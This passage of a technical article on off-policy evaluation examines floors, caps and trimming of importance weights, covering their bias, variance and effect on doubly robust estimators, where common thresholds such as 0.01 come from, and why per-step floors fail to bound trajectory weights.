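If the evaluation policy is stochastic, the floor reduces weights at least as much as the cap does, because a floored ratio cannot exceed π/c, whereas the cap allows up to 1/c. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes the correspondence c ≈ 1/M as approximate. In the last row of the table, both policies take the action once in a thousand cases, so the original weight of 1 is harmless. The cap leaves that weight unchanged, but the floor cuts it to 0.1.

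This matters most when there are many actions, because a floor that is low for a choice between two treatments can be very high for a choice among 80 items. In the Open Bandit Dataset, the evaluation policy shows each of 80 items with probability 0.0125. A cap of 100 on the weights would affect only items that the website showed with a probability below 0.000125. A floor of 0.01 on the behaviour probability would reduce every weight to 1.25 or less, so an item with a weight of 12 would lose about nine tenths of its influence.

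Papers use the same names for different operations. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a 2012 paper on computational advertising, uses "clipped weights" to remove the contribution of poorly explored regions, which is trimming. *Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) uses "clipping" for a cap, and mentions that others call the cap "truncating" or "trimming". A statement that a study clipped at 0.01 is therefore ambiguous without the formula.

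Trimming can also change what the analyst estimates. If the analyst averages over only the remaining records, the result estimates the policy's value in the situations that the log covers well. That may be useful, but it is not the policy's value across all situations. With a floor, the analyst still estimates the value across all situations, but the estimate is biased.

### The bias from a single decision

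Suppose the behaviour probabilities are the true ones. In a state s, the average of the floored ratio times the reward is

Σₐ b(a|s) × π(a|s)/max(b(a|s), c) × R(s,a)

Where b is at least c, the behaviour probability cancels as before. Where b is smaller, a factor b/c is left over. Subtracting the true value gives

Bias = − Σ π(a|s) × (1 − b(a|s)/c) × R(s,a), summed over the actions with b(a|s) < c

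Every factor in this sum except R is zero or positive, so the bias is zero or downward if no reward is negative. The bias is small if the evaluation policy rarely takes actions whose behaviour probability is below the floor, or if those actions earn little. It does not depend on the number of records, so collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Lichtenberg and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for a cap and reach the same conclusion about the direction of the bias.

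If all rewards are negative, as when they record costs or deaths, the floor biases the estimate upward. A policy that often takes rare actions then looks better than it is, because the floor removes part of its losses. An analyst who wants estimates that err on the low side can add a constant to make all rewards non-negative before applying the floor, and subtract it afterwards.

Setting R = 1 everywhere gives the average of the floored weights themselves:

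Average floored weight = 1 − Σ π(a|s) × (1 − b(a|s)/c) ≤ 1

The sum again covers only the actions below the floor. Unmodified weights average exactly 1, so the shortfall from 1 measures how much of the evaluation policy's behaviour the floor has removed. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the floor biases the estimate downward by at most r_max times the shortfall. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses this kind of bound for trimmed weights, and widens its confidence intervals to cover the rewards that trimming may have removed. With trimming, an average weight of 0.7 means that 30% of the evaluation policy's behaviour is missing from the estimate.

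The observed average weight varies by chance, so it only estimates the shortfall. The inequality also assumes that the behaviour probabilities are the true ones. If they are estimates and are too small, the floored weights can average more than 1, as in the example where the true probability is c + ε and the estimate is c.

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights, which in effect spreads the missing share over the rest of the data. In a large log, the WIS estimate with a floor is still too low on average if the actions below the floor earn more than the others, and too high if they earn less.

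### How the error depends on the amount of data

A small example shows when the floor is worth its bias. Suppose every reward is 1, so every policy has value 1. The evaluation policy is deterministic. The behaviour policy takes the evaluation policy's action with probability 0.5 in 95% of contexts and with probability 0.001 in the other 5%. The analyst knows these probabilities.

Without a floor, ordinary importance sampling (IS) has no bias. The second moment of the weight is

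0.95 × 1/0.5 + 0.05 × 1/0.001 = 1.9 + 50 = 51.9

The variance of the estimate is (51.9 − 1)/n, or 50.9/n. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% of contexts in which the required action is rare.

With c = 0.01, the weight in these contexts drops from 1,000 to 100. The average weight is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.955, so the bias is −0.045. The second moment is

0.95 × 1/0.5 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 100² = 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4

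The variance is (2.4 − 0.955²)/n, or about 1.49/n, which is 34 times smaller than before. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias. Its last row is for trimming at 0.01, with the dropped records still counted in n.

| | Average estimate | Error, n = 1,000 | Error, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 | 0.226 | 0.023 |
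| Floor at 0.01 | 0.955 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Trimming at 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.059 | 0.050 |

With 1,000 records, the floor reduces the error to about a quarter. With 100,000 records, it doubles it. The errors are equal when

50.9/n = 1.49/n + 0.045²

which gives n of about 24,000. Beyond that point, the unmodified weights are better, because their variance keeps shrinking while the floor's bias stays at 0.045.

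The reduction at n = 1,000 comes from about 5% of logs. The expected number of records that combine a rare context with the required action is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.05, so about 95% of logs contain none. In those logs the floor changes nothing, and the estimate averages 0.95 either way. Most of the remaining logs contain exactly one such record. It adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the unmodified estimate, raising it to about 1.95, but adds only 0.1 to the floored estimate. The floor prevents this rare, large error but adds no information about the contexts that the log barely covers.

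A confidence interval from floored weights can mislead because it correctly measures how much the estimate varies by chance but leaves out the bias. In the example, the floored estimate at n = 100,000 has a standard error of about 0.004, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.947 to 0.963. The true value of 1 lies almost 12 standard errors above the average estimate.

In exchange, the floor gives much stronger guarantees about chance variation. No weight can exceed 1/c, so an analyst can calculate a confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality for bounded data, as Strehl and colleagues do. The interval widens only slowly as the confidence level rises, which Metelli and colleagues showed cannot be guaranteed in general for unmodified weights. The analyst must still extend the interval upwards by the largest possible bias for it to cover the true value reliably.

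Modifying weights achieves little if none are very large to begin with. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares estimators for policies that select a fixed number of cases. It tests caps of 5, 10 and 50 on data in which no weight exceeded 50. The median change in error was zero to four decimal places for every cap, and a cap of 10 helped in at most a quarter of the settings. Large maximum weights were associated with large errors, but capping the weights did not remove the errors. The paper recommends capping weights where they are unbounded, but cautions against expecting this to make up for poor overlap.

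### Can the downward bias be corrected?

The floor lowers the estimates of some policies much more than others, so it can mislead even an analyst who only wants to know which policy is best. The estimate for the behaviour policy may barely change, while a policy that mostly takes rare actions loses nearly all its estimated value.

Aouali and colleagues give an example with 100 actions. Action 1 earns 0.1 on average, and each later action earns 0.001 less than the one before. The behaviour policy takes action 50 with probability 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other 99. Each of those has a probability of about 0.0005, so a policy that always takes one of them has weights of 1,980. Aouali and colleagues cap the weights at 100, which for these deterministic policies is the same as a floor of 0.01.

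Always taking action 1 is the best policy, with a value of 0.1, but its capped estimate averages only about 0.005. Always taking action 50 is worth 0.051, and its estimate still averages 0.051. The capped estimates therefore consistently rank action 50 higher, and an analyst who picks the policy with the highest estimate would keep to what the behaviour policy already does, at about half the achievable reward. Without the cap, the ranking would be unreliable, because with the example's 50,000 records the standard error for action 1 is about 0.063, larger than the difference in value between the two policies.

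*Double Clipping* proposes to offset the downward bias by raising small weights as well as lowering large ones. Lichtenberg and colleagues, who work at Amazon Music, use the weight

max( min(π/b, U), 1/L )

where U is the cap and 1/L is a lower limit on the ratio. Raising small ratios adds an upward bias when rewards are non-negative, and the two biases partly cancel. As U and L both approach 1, every weight approaches 1 and the estimate becomes the average logged reward.

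They tested this in a simulation with eight actions and 300 records, in which the evaluation policy tended to prefer the actions that the behaviour policy tended to avoid. Over 100 repetitions with U = L, double clipping had a lower mean squared error than the cap alone. They offer no method for choosing U and L, and their theory does not show when the combined bias is smaller than that of the ordinary cap. The cap removes reward from records of actions that the evaluation policy favours, and the lower limit adds reward from records of actions that it avoids, so the two biases cancel only if their sizes happen to match.

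This problem is clearest when the evaluation policy is deterministic. Lichtenberg and colleagues assume that all ratios are above zero, but under a deterministic policy every record with a different action has ratio 0. In the worked example above, about 52% of records have weight 0. Raising these weights to 0.086 would bring the average estimate back to 1, but only because the other actions also give a reward of 1. If they gave a reward of 0, the estimate would stay at 0.955. In hospital data, the lower limit would count the outcomes of patients who received a treatment that the policy never gives.

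### Actions that the floor makes look alike

A floor erases the differences between probabilities below it. If the behaviour policy takes one action with probability 0.009 and another with probability 0.0001, a floor of 0.01 gives both the same denominator. The first action appears about 90 times as often in the log, and its weight is only 10% too small, while the second action's weight is 100 times too small. Aouali and colleagues object that this discards information about which actions the behaviour policy was more likely to take.

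Their alternative, *exponential smoothing*, raises the behaviour probability to a power α between 0 and 1:

smoothed ratio = π(a|s) / b(a|s)^α

With α = 1 this is the ordinary ratio, and with α = 0 the denominator is 1. For any α above 0, rarer actions still have smaller denominators. At α = 0.94, about the value in their main experiments, a deterministic policy's weights for the two actions are about 84 and 5,800, compared with 111 and 10,000 without smoothing. With rewards between 0 and 1, the size of the bias is at most the average of 1 − b^(1−α) over the actions the evaluation policy takes. The bias therefore approaches 0 as α approaches 1, while the variance grows.

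Smoothing has two drawbacks for evaluation. It sets no upper limit on the weights, since b^α still approaches 0 as b does. It also changes the weights of common actions, which a floor does not. At α = 0.94, an action with b = 0.5 loses about 4% of its weight. In the worked example with 1,000 records, even the best choice of α gives an error of about 0.145, compared with 0.059 for the floor. The example favours the floor, because it has a sharp divide between well-covered and nearly uncovered contexts and all rewards are equal. But it shows that preserving the order of the probabilities does not guarantee a smaller error.

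In 2023, Aouali and colleagues turned image-classification datasets into logs of decisions and trained new policies on them. The policies trained with smoothing mostly earned more reward than those trained with a floor, a result that seemed to favour smoothing strongly. However, each method had its own *pessimistic* training objective, which subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the objective.

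The doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) reports experiments that separate the effect of how the weights are modified from the effect of the objective. When all methods used the same objective, derived directly from a theoretical bound, the floor and exponential smoothing performed about equally well. Under a second, more heuristic objective, smoothing did somewhat better. Changing the objective while keeping the floor made a larger difference than replacing the floor with smoothing. Aouali concludes that the earlier gains came mostly from the objective. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues had already reported in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) that standard ways of modifying the weights were effective.

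These results address the claim that smoothing trains much better policies, but they are weaker evidence about evaluation. Training only requires finding a good policy, while evaluation requires an accurate estimate of its value, and the thesis notes that the choice of weights mainly affects that accuracy. The thesis also includes a compromise called *implicit exploration*, which divides by b + γ for a small constant γ. With γ = 0.01, the two rare actions get weights of about 53 and 99 under a deterministic policy. They remain distinguishable, no weight exceeds 100, and an action with b = 0.5 loses only 2% of its weight.

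### Doubly robust estimators lose their protection

The doubly robust (DR) estimator uses the weights to correct the reward model's errors, so reducing the weights also reduces the correction. For a single decision with true behaviour probabilities, the bias of DR with a floor is

Bias = − Σ π(a|s) × (1 − b(a|s)/c) × (R(s,a) − Q̂(s,a)), summed over the actions with b(a|s) < c

This is the earlier formula with the model's error in place of the reward. If the model is right, the bias is zero and the floor only reduces variance, but if it is wrong about actions below the floor, most of its error remains. With b = 0.001 and c = 0.01, for example, the floor keeps a tenth of the correction, whereas trimming removes all of it.

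The direction of the bias is no longer known in advance. Suppose the model predicts a 90% survival rate for a rare treatment that only 50% of patients survive. The floored DR estimate for a policy that always gives this treatment then averages 86%, because the correction removes only a tenth of the model's 40-point error. Strehl and colleagues' result that the estimate errs on the low side therefore does not hold for DR, even if all rewards are positive.

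Ma, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from trimming in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap*. One of their simulations uses a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how an outcome changes over time in a treated and an untreated group. The *propensity score*, a unit's probability of treatment given its characteristics, corresponds to the behaviour probability. The estimator weights untreated units in proportion to the score divided by 1 minus the score, so a score of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99. Ma and colleagues dropped untreated units with scores above 1 − h and ran the simulation 10,000 times, with 10,000 units each time and a true effect of zero.

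The table shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

| Threshold h | Propensity model right, outcome model wrong | Outcome model right, propensity model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 93.8% | 75.6% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.025 | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.10 | 33.8% | 94.8% |

When the outcome model is wrong, coverage falls from 93.8% to 33.8% as the threshold rises, although a doubly robust estimator should still work in this case. Trimming helps when the outcome model is right, because it removes extreme weights that come from a wrong propensity model. After trimming, the estimator therefore depends on the outcome model alone. At a threshold of h = 0.01, coverage falls by only 1.5 percentage points in this simulation, but a fixed threshold leaves a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows. The confidence intervals do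 narrow, so coverage would be worse in a larger sample.

Ma and colleagues use the dropped units in a more stable way. They fit a low-degree polynomial to describe how the terms being averaged behave as the denominator approaches zero, then use it to estimate the dropped units' average contribution. This restored coverage to between 94% and 95% at every threshold in the table, under both kinds of model error.

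Ma and colleagues also applied the correction to survey data on whether American 401(k) retirement accounts increase household savings. The standard doubly robust estimate was that participation reduces net financial assets by $13,042, a result caused by two of the 9,910 observations, which had weights of about 31 and 98. The corrected estimate was an increase of $8,864, in line with earlier research. The correction requires the average contribution to vary smoothly near the boundary, and they developed it for estimating the effects of treatments, not for weights that multiply over a long sequence of decisions.

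## Where the value 0.01 comes from and how well it works

The formulas for bias and variance hold for any floor and give no particular reason to choose 0.01. Some software uses 0.01 by default, and some published studies use it. Other thresholds in use range from a trillionth to a tenth, and they don't all apply to the same quantity.

### Thresholds in use

Evaluation studies have used 0.01 since at least 2010, when Strehl and colleagues set floors of 0.01 and 0.05 on estimated probabilities. The 100-action example by Aouali and colleagues uses a cap of 100, which amounts to the same limit.

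Software defaults vary more. DoubleML, a library for estimating treatment effects, is available for Python and R. Recent Python releases raise estimated treatment probabilities below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower those above 0.99 to 0.99. The R version does the same with a threshold of 10⁻¹², which allows weights of up to a trillion and in practice only prevents division by zero. The two versions can therefore give different results on the same data with default settings. EconML, another Python library, uses 10⁻⁶ in its doubly robust learner. The R package ltmle, which handles sequences of treatments, has a default of 0.01 but applies it to the product of the probabilities over the steps.

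The best-known threshold with a derivation is 0.1, ten times larger than 0.01. In *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2009), Crump, Hotz and colleagues recommend dropping everyone whose probability of treatment e is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A person's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to 1/(e(1 − e)), and the variance is lowest if the analyst drops everyone for whom this number is more than twice its average among those who remain. If e is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best cut-off is almost exactly 0.1, and Crump and colleagues found 0.1 to be a good approximation for many other distributions.

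That derivation does not apply to a floor in off-policy evaluation. It is for trimming, where the analyst can switch to estimating the average effect among the people who remain. It also assumes two treatments. The sepsis data have 25 dose combinations, so the average probability of an action is 0.04, and a cut-off of 0.1 would remove most of the choices clinicians made.

Two studies from 2026 use other values. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* builds a floor of 0.02 into the behaviour policy that generates the data, so the true probabilities never fall below 0.02 and the floor causes no bias. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) cap an estimated ratio at 100 in simulations and at 20 on real advertising data.

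| Source | Threshold | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Strehl and colleagues | 0.01 and 0.05 | Estimated behaviour probability (floor) |
| DoubleML for Python | 0.01 | Estimated treatment probability (floor) |
| DoubleML for R | 10⁻¹² | Estimated treatment probability (floor) |
| EconML | 10⁻⁶ | Estimated treatment probability (floor) |
| ltmle | 0.01 | Product of probabilities over steps (floor) |
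| Crump and colleagues | 0.1 | Estimated treatment probability (trimming) |
| *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* | 0.02 | The behaviour policy itself |
| Malmir and colleagues | 20 and 100 | Estimated ratio (cap) |
| Tang and Wiens | 0.01 | Evaluation policy (softening) |

In the last row, 0.01 refers to the softening of the evaluation policy described earlier, not to a floor. The recommended action keeps a probability of 0.99, so if the behaviour policy takes it once in 10,000 cases, its weight is still 9,900.

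### What a limit of 100 guarantees

A floor of 0.01 means that no single decision counts more than 100 times. If the behaviour probabilities are the true ones, this also limits the variance. The floored weights average at most 1 and none exceeds 100, so their mean square is at most 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that

standard error ≤ √(100/n) = 10/√n

The limit on the standard error is 0.45 for 500 records, which is too large to be useful for estimating a survival rate. It falls to 0.1 for 10,000 records and 0.01 for a million. The actual standard error is usually much smaller, but the limits show that the same floor protects a small log much less than a large one. A single record can shift the estimate by 20 percentage points in a log of 500, and by 0.01 percentage points in a log of a million.

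Another argument for 0.01 is that small probabilities are hard to estimate. An action with probability 0.01 should appear about 5 times in 500 records, which gives the estimated probability a standard error of about 45% of its value. In 10,000 records the action should appear about 100 times, and the standard error falls to about 10%. An analyst with a few thousand records therefore has good reason to distrust estimates much below 0.01. This argument also depends on the amount of data, and it understates the error if the probability varies from patient to patient, because the analyst then has fewer comparable cases for each estimate.

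### Floors that fall as the data grow

A fixed floor leaves a bias that more data cannot remove, so one alternative is to lower the floor as the log grows. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) proposes capping each weight at √n times the average weight. The paper deals with computer simulation, where the analyst draws the samples and knows the probabilities. The average weight is about 1, so the cap is about √n, which corresponds to a floor of 1/√n for a deterministic policy.

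A cap of √n is sensible because a record with that weight shifts the average by at most √n/n = 1/√n, about the size of the ordinary sampling error in an unweighted average of n records. The cap also keeps rising with n, so the bias goes to zero.

Gruber, Phillips and colleagues (2022) study a similar rule in *Data-Adaptive Selection of the Propensity Score Truncation Level*, a paper on estimating the effect of a single treatment. They recommend the floor

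c = 5 / (√n × ln n)

which the R package tmle uses by default.

| Records | Floor 1/√n | Largest weight | Floor 5/(√n ln n) | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.045 | 22 | 0.036 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.0054 | 184 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.00036 | 2,763 |

The first rule gives a floor of 0.01 at exactly 10,000 records, and the second does at about 3,700. Both give a floor of about 0.04 for a hospital log of 500 patients and 0.001 or lower for a website with millions of visits.

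The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimate under each rule for the earlier example, in which 5% of contexts have a behaviour probability of 0.001 and every reward is 1.

| Floor | Error, n = 1,000 | Error, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.023 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| 1/√n | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| 5/(√n ln n) | 0.058 | 0.021 |

With 1,000 records, the three floors perform almost equally well. With 100,000 records, the fixed floor has twice the error of the rule by Gruber and colleagues, and that rule does slightly better than no floor. The √n rule still clips too much at that size. How the rules compare depends on the example, because neither formula accounts for how often the evaluation policy chooses actions whose behaviour probability is below the floor.

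### Choosing the threshold by estimated error

A more ambitious approach is to choose the threshold that minimises the mean squared error for a given log and policy. The variance can be estimated at least roughly from the log, but the bias is harder to estimate because it depends on the rewards of actions that rarely appear there.

One substitute for the bias is the difference between the clipped and unclipped estimates. It is least reliable when clipping matters most, because the unclipped estimate is then very noisy. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an upper bound on the bias, with the aim of finding the best policy in a large class. In the paper's illustration with 1,000 individuals, the search picks the worse of two policies 36.5% of the time because the estimate of that policy's value is much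 noisier.

Their estimator is a doubly robust one for a single decision, and it requires known behaviour probabilities. Let b be the behaviour probability of the action that the policy requires. Wherever 1/b exceeds a threshold τ, the estimator drops the weighted correction and relies on the reward model alone. This is trimming of the correction, although Liu and colleagues call it clipping. For rewards and predictions between 0 and R, they prove that

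mean squared error ≤ R² × ( q² + (2/n) × (mean of w² with dropped weights set to 0) + 2/n )

where q is the share of contexts in which 1/b exceeds τ. The first term bounds the squared bias and the others bound the variance. Raising τ makes q smaller and the mean square larger.

Liu and colleagues replace q and the mean square by their values in the log and choose the τ that minimises the result. The result changes only when τ passes a value of 1/b that occurs in the data, so they can sort these values, compare at most n + 1 possibilities and write the best one as an explicit formula. The formula holds for any policy, so a policy search algorithm does not need a separate tuning procedure for each candidate. Their proof also implies that the rule drops k contexts only if 1/b is at least about √k in each of them. For example, it can drop 500 contexts only if b is below about 0.045 in all of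 them.

So the threshold minimises an upper bound on the error, as estimated from the sample, but may not minimise the error itself. In the example with rare contexts, dropping them reduces the bound in logs of up to about 40,000 records. If the reward model predicts zero everywhere, dropping them reduces the actual error only up to about 20,000 records. If the reward model is accurate, dropping them doesn't increase the error at any log size. The bound is the same in both cases because it allows for the largest model error possible within the range of rewards.

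Like every variance estimate from a log, the variance part misses large weights that don't appear in the log. In the example, about 61% of logs with 10,000 records contain no record with weight 1,000. For these logs, the rule estimates little variance and keeps everything. This doesn't harm the estimate, since there is no large weight to drop, but a high threshold is not evidence that the log covers the policy well.

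*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* tests two estimators tuned by estimated mean squared error. One drops the doubly robust correction when the weight exceeds a threshold, much like the estimator of Liu and colleagues. In 94.9% of 2,700 runs, the selected threshold was higher than every weight in the data, so no corrections were dropped. The other replaces b by (1 − α)b + α/2, which is never less than α/2 and so works like a soft floor. The tuning selected α = 0, meaning no floor, in 75% of runs. The largest weight in these runs was typically between 2 and 5, so there was little variance for either method to remove.

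### Failures with no weight above 50

The same benchmark offers the most direct test of whether limiting the weights makes an estimate reliable. Its evaluation policies rank people by how much they are expected to benefit from a treatment and treat the top fraction, from 10% to 100%. The data come from five sources: a synthetic dataset, one with real patient characteristics and simulated outcomes, a job-training trial and two marketing trials. The true value of each policy is known exactly for the first two datasets, but for the trials the benchmark uses an estimate from the randomised data, which has some error.

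The behaviour policies are artificial. Each one treats people with a probability that rises with a score, and a parameter called the temperature controls how sharply it rises. The benchmark varies the choice of score, giving 540 settings with ten repetitions each. A setting counts as a failure if the median error of ordinary importance sampling (IS) exceeds 10% of the reference value.

The table shows the results. All columns except the last are for the sharpest behaviour policies.

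| Score behind the behaviour policy | Median largest weight | Median effective sample size | Failures | Failures, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the evaluation policy's | 4.0 | 56% of the log | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| From a different learned model | 16.2 | 42% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Unrelated to the evaluation policy | 50.0 | 19% | 31.7% | 11.7% |

IS still fails in nearly a third of the settings with the sharpest unrelated policies, even though the behaviour probabilities are exact in these runs and no weight exceeds 50. Part of the failure rate in the first row is due to the design choice to give those behaviour policies the evaluation policy's score but not its cut-off for treatment. When they were centred on that cut-off, the three rates were 0%, 1.7% and 26.7%, so the main pattern remains.

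This can happen even with bounded weights. For a deterministic policy and a large log, the effective sample size as a share of the log is one over the average of 1/b. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the required action with probability 0.98 in 60% of contexts and 0.02 in the other 40%. The average of 1/b is 0.6/0.98 + 0.4/0.02, or 20.6, so the effective sample size is about 4.9% of the log. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 2.5%, so 10,000 records are worth about 250. A large group of records with fairly large weights reduces the effective sample size, and a bound on each weight does not prevent that.

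This also explains why additional caps hardly changed the errors in this benchmark. They did not help even in the worst settings. A cap of 5 raised the 99th percentile of the error from 0.078 to 0.085, because it added bias without removing much variance.

Caps do help when the weights are larger. In further runs, the benchmark lowered the behaviour policy's own minimum probability. At a minimum of 0.005, weights can reach 200, and capping them reduced the median error of IS by about a fifth, from 0.111 to 0.090. The doubly robust estimator, which also uses a reward model, had an error of about 0.037 in the same runs without any cap, about two thirds lower than that of uncapped IS.

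The exact failure rates are not a reliable guide to other data, because all the logs are artificial and the 10% criterion suits some outcomes better than others. In an additional test on the survival of twins, no setting failed by this criterion, yet the error of IS was 62% of the difference between the best and the worst policy, which is a serious error for an analyst choosing between policies.

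### When the probabilities are estimates

The failures above occur with exact behaviour probabilities, which hospital analysts do not have. The benchmark therefore repeats all 540 settings with probabilities estimated by three methods: a flexible model based on decision trees, logistic regression, and the overall share of people treated, which ignores their characteristics. It sets a floor of 0.02 on all the estimates. The middle columns of the table give the average relative error on the two datasets with exact values.

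| Behaviour probabilities | IS failures | Error of IS | Error of WIS | Error of DR | ESS as a warning (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.3% | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.85 |
| Decision trees | 62.8% | 0.349 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 46.3% | 0.137 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.54 |
| Overall share treated | 37.2% | 0.219 | 0.103 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

Estimating the probabilities increased the failure rate of IS from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, a larger effect than that of any other change in the benchmark. The most flexible model increased it the most because it produced the most extreme probabilities. Even so, the typical largest weight under that model was only 11.8, so in at least half of the settings the floor of 0.02 changed no weight that entered the estimate, and a floor of 0.01 would not have either.

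A floor only corrects probability estimates that are below it. Suppose the evaluation policy treats half of the patients, and the behaviour policy agrees with it 90% of the time for every patient. The true weight of each agreeing record is 1/0.9, or 1.11. An analyst who uses the overall share treated, 50%, as the behaviour probability assigns a weight of 2. The weights then average 1.8 and the IS estimate is 80% too high, even though every probability is far above the floor. The error cancels in weighted importance sampling (WIS), which is why WIS does so much better than IS in the table.

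The last column shows how well a low effective sample size (ESS) warns of failure. It gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a lower ESS than a randomly chosen success. A perfect warning scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The AUC is 0.85 with exact probabilities but only 0.05 with the overall share treated. In the second case, failing settings nearly always have a higher ESS than successful ones, so they look safer.

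In the example, all the nonzero weights equal 2, so the ESS is the number of agreeing records, which is 90% of the log. If the behaviour policy agreed only half the time, the ESS would fall to 50%, but a weight of 2 would then be correct. The ESS is therefore highest where the estimated probabilities are most wrong. You can still detect the problem from the average weight, which is 1.8, because correct weights average 1.

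Malmir and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated advertising data. They estimated their weights with a classifier that learns to tell which policy chose an advert. When they hid all the adverts' features from the classifier, the estimated ESS rose from 59% to 100% of the log, because the classifier could no longer distinguish the policies and gave every record the same weight. But the share of trials in which importance weighting identified the best policy fell from 62% to 27%.

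The 37% to 63% range probably comes from a hard case. The artificial behaviour policies depend on a score that is difficult to recover from people's characteristics, and even the best model's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true ones. Clinicians who follow a simple protocol would be easier to model. Even with exact probabilities, the ESS is much more useful for identifying risky logs than for deciding which of several policies to distrust within one log. Its median within-log correlation with the error was only −0.11 across 450 logs.

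### Caps of 10, 20 and 100 on advertising data

Malmir and colleagues at Meta tested whether the exact threshold matters for caps when the behaviour probabilities are unavailable. If it hardly mattered, 0.01 would be as good as any other value. An advert passes through auctions, filters and business rules before anyone sees it, and the system does not record the probability of the final choice. Their classifier estimates how much more often the candidate policies would show an advert to a given user than the current system does. They cap this ratio and use it to weight the records when training a model that predicts clicks. They estimate a policy's value as the model's average prediction for the adverts that the policy would show.

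They compared caps of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 in 350 simulated trials, where they knew the true values. At every level of overlap, the average errors under caps of 10, 20 and 100 were within 0.52 percentage points of each other. With poor overlap, all three reduced the error by 4.1 to 8.2 points compared with no weighting, and a cap of 5 did somewhat worse. A cap of 1, which prevents any record from counting extra, lost most of the benefit when overlap was poor but gave the smallest errors when it was very good.

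The one irregular result was at the lowest level of overlap, where choosing the policy with the highest estimate led to a larger loss under caps of 5 and 20 (0.0137) than under caps of 1, 10 and 100 (0.0036). Caps on either side of 20 did well, so this is more likely due to a few unlucky trials than to any property of the number 20.

This is good evidence that the cap has little effect on this method, but weak evidence about a floor of 0.01. Here the weights only influence which records the click model fits most closely, whereas importance sampling multiplies outcomes by the weights, so changing the largest weights changes the estimate directly. In the 2010 advertising study, raising the floor from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered one policy's estimated click rate by more than a quarter. Malmir and colleagues also tested their method on real traffic, but only with a cap of 20.

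### What kind of convention 0.01 is

The value 0.01 is a round default that suits some logs by coincidence. In the example with rare contexts, the best floor is about 0.02 for 1,000 records, 0.003 for 10,000 and 0.0012 for 100,000. The best floor is 0.01 when the log has about 2,200 records. That number would change if rare contexts made up a different share of the log or had different rewards.

For one decision between two treatments, with a few thousand records, 0.01 is therefore close to the value the sample-size rules give. It has much less support for a choice among 80 items or a log of millions of visits. Calling it standard does not justify it in those cases, especially since the default differs by a factor of ten billion between two versions of the same library.

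The sample-size rules also assume that each record has a single weight. The limits on that weight proposed by Ionides and by Gruber and colleagues grow roughly as √n, and are 22 to 28 for 500 records. A floor of 0.01 at each of 30 steps limits each step ratio to 100, but neither rule covers the product of those ratios.

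## Why a floor on each step does not bound the weight of a trajectory

A floor c on the behaviour probability keeps each step ratio at or below 1/c. The trajectory weight multiplies T of these ratios, so the floor guarantees only that

w ≤ (1/c)ᵀ

With c = 0.01, this limit is 100 for one decision, 10,000 for two and a million for three. For the 30 decisions of the tumour simulation, it is 10⁶⁰. A floor of 0.01 therefore guarantees a weight of at most 100 only for patients whose records contain a single decision.

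### Three steps are enough

The weights in the tumour simulation stay at or below about 2.1 only when they are computed with the true probabilities, and estimated probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose the fitted model gives the recommended action a probability of 0.01 or less at a few steps of one trajectory, although the true value is 0.975. With the floor, the ratio at each of these steps is 100.

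The table shows how such errors affect the estimate when they occur in only one of the 234 trajectories that agree with the evaluation policy throughout, in a log of 500.

| Steps at the floor | Weight of that trajectory | Average weight in the log | Its share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.4% | 234 |
| 1 | 208 | 1.4 | 29% | 11 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 42 | 98% | 1.05 |
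| 3 | 1,980,000 | 3,963 | 99.97% | 1.0005 |

With three steps at the floor, the weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate is nearly equal to one patient's outcome. Ordinary importance sampling (IS) does worse, since it would estimate the policy's value at 3,963 even if every return were 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In base 10, a step with the correct probability adds 0.011 to the logarithm of the weight, so 30 of them add 0.33, which gives a weight of 10^0.33, or about 2.1. A step at the floor adds 2, which is the most any step can add, but the floor does not limit how many steps add that much. Three of them and 27 steps with the correct probability add up to 6.3, which gives a weight of about 2 million.

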